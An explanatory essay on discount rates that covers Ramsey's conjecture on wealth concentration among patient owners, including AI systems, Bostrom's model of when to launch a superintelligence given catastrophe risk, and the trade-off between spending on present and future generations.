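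Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that a society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) reached this result for households with different but constant discount rates. The economist Takashi Hayashi explains that, at a fixed interest rate, people divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence. In a whole economy, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, eventually dropping below the discount rate of everyone except the most patient. The others then run down their wealth.

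Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that if households can't borrow, the most patient one owns all the capital after some finite time. They also proved that this outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. An economy can be efficient in this sense even if nearly everyone in it owns nothing.

The result could apply more strongly to AI systems than to people, because an AI could keep the same discount rate for centuries, while a patient person dies and may leave her wealth to spendthrift heirs. Wealth could also become concentrated without anyone setting out to build a patient AI. If designers gave many AIs that own assets slightly different rates for unrelated reasons, the one with the lowest rate would slowly become wealthier than the rest.

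Other differences between owners can outweigh patience. With logarithmic utility, an owner's wealth grows at the rate of return minus δ, so the wealth of an owner with a δ of 3 per cent who earns 8 per cent grows about as fast as that of an owner with a δ of 0.1 per cent who earns 5. A tax of 3 per cent a year on the patient owner's wealth alone would also remove its lead, and voters could introduce one at any time during the 158 years. If the patient owner expected voters to confiscate its wealth, it would have a reason to spend sooner, as it would if it expected extinction.

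*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, models population growth as the arrival of new people who have no wealth and whom existing owners do not plan for. Less patient people can then keep some capital permanently, though in other cases the most patient still own it all.

Today AI systems mostly manage money that belongs to people and companies. If an AI invests for an impatient client, its own patience will not make her rich, because she can withdraw the money and spend it. Ramsey's argument applies only if the AI also decides how much to pay out. A charitable foundation that let a patient AI set its yearly spending could grow as the theory describes, even though the AI owned nothing.

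### When to deploy a superintelligence

Discount rates also affect whether and when people should want a superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the risk that it kills everyone with the chance that it greatly extends people's lives. He counts only people alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

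If the only choice is between launching a superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97 per cent. Discounting future years of life lowers that limit sharply. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch count as about 33, and the 40 expected without a launch count as 18, so the largest acceptable risk is 44 per cent. At a discount rate of 17.5 per cent, the largest acceptable risk is 12 per cent.

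Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ is the risk afterwards (1/1,400), ρ is the discount rate on future years of life, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. A higher ρ lowers the acceptable risk and so lengthens the wait. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50 per cent and that each year of work removes a tenth of what remains.

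| Discount rate on life-years | Wait, life equally good after launch | Risk at launch | Wait, life twice as good | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 19% | 9.2 years | 19% |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 17% | 7.7 years | 22% |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 15% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 13% | 5.7 years | 28% |

(The waits are those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except for the 9.2 years, which follows from its formulas, as do the risks.)

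In the left half of the table, discounting leads to a later launch. The main benefit of success is extra centuries of life, which a discounter values less, while the risk of dying at launch is near. In the right half, discounting leads to an earlier launch because waiting delays the better life, and an impatient person minds that delay more. So whether a more impatient AI would recommend going faster or slower depends on how good it expects life to be afterwards.

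The differences in the table are only a few years, but they become much larger when safety work is slow. If safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year and life is as good after launch as before, the optimal choice in the model is to launch immediately at a discount rate of zero, wait 29 years at 3 per cent and wait 56 years at 5 per cent. If life is twice as good after launch, the optimal choice is to launch immediately at 1.5, 3 and 5 per cent.

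With a constant discount rate, people who repeated the calculation each year would eventually launch, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls. Bostrom notes that hyperbolic discounting could instead make them postpone the launch repeatedly. He gives the example of someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. An exponential discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent a minute to explain this. In the same way, people might approve a launch planned for ten years' time, then find the danger too close when the day came.

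Whether future people count matters more than the discount rate. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view, which includes everyone who might ever live, and argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because a good future could last for billions. If we keep the 50 per cent risk, falling by a tenth each year, but give equal weight to everyone over the next billion years, the best wait is about 170 years instead of 9.4. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each year until a successful launch removes it, the best wait is 38 years.

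Even slight discounting undermines the argument for a delay of millions of years. Suppose waiting would raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 50 to 51 per cent. At a δ of 0.1 per cent, that gain would justify a delay of about 20 years, and at 3 per cent, about eight months.

The 2026 paper does not retract the earlier argument. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and says his models alone don't support any particular policy. Even among people alive now, no single launch date suits everyone. The old and the ill may not survive a ten-year wait, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch. Young, healthy people have more time to wait for a lower risk.

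### The cost to people now and the cost to people later

In the spending example, a planner with a δ of 0.1 per cent gives people now 0.1 units a year, a thirtieth of what they would get at 3 per cent. People two centuries later are far richer, receiving 1,803 units a year instead of the 164 they would get under the 3 per cent plan. Under logarithmic utility, doubling what people receive is equally valuable for both generations. A planner with a higher η would ask people now for a much smaller sacrifice.

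The losses from an impatient planner fall on people who are poor. With a δ of 17.5 per cent, people fifty years from now receive 0.03 units a year, less than a five-hundredth of what the first generation received. They can't undo the mistake, because the wealth is gone. If a planner has been too patient, a later generation can at least decide to spend more, although too late to help those who went without.

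For a superintelligence that plans for many generations, setting δ well above the return on wealth is therefore the worse error. That does not justify leaving people now with almost nothing, because a planner can guarantee them a minimum without discounting anyone's well-being. In the example, it could set aside 40 of the 100 units to provide 2 units a year for ever from their earnings, and apply the patient rule to the other 60. People now would receive 2.06 units a year instead of 0.1. People in two centuries would receive about 1,084, which is 40 per cent less than under the purely patient plan but more than six times what they would get at 3 per cent.

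The burden also depends on where the wealth comes from. If the 100 units are all that people have, and they now live on 3 a year, cutting that to 0.1 would be a catastrophe. If a superintelligence first made the world a hundred times richer, even a planner with a δ of 0.1 per cent would spend 10 units a year, more than three times what people live on now.
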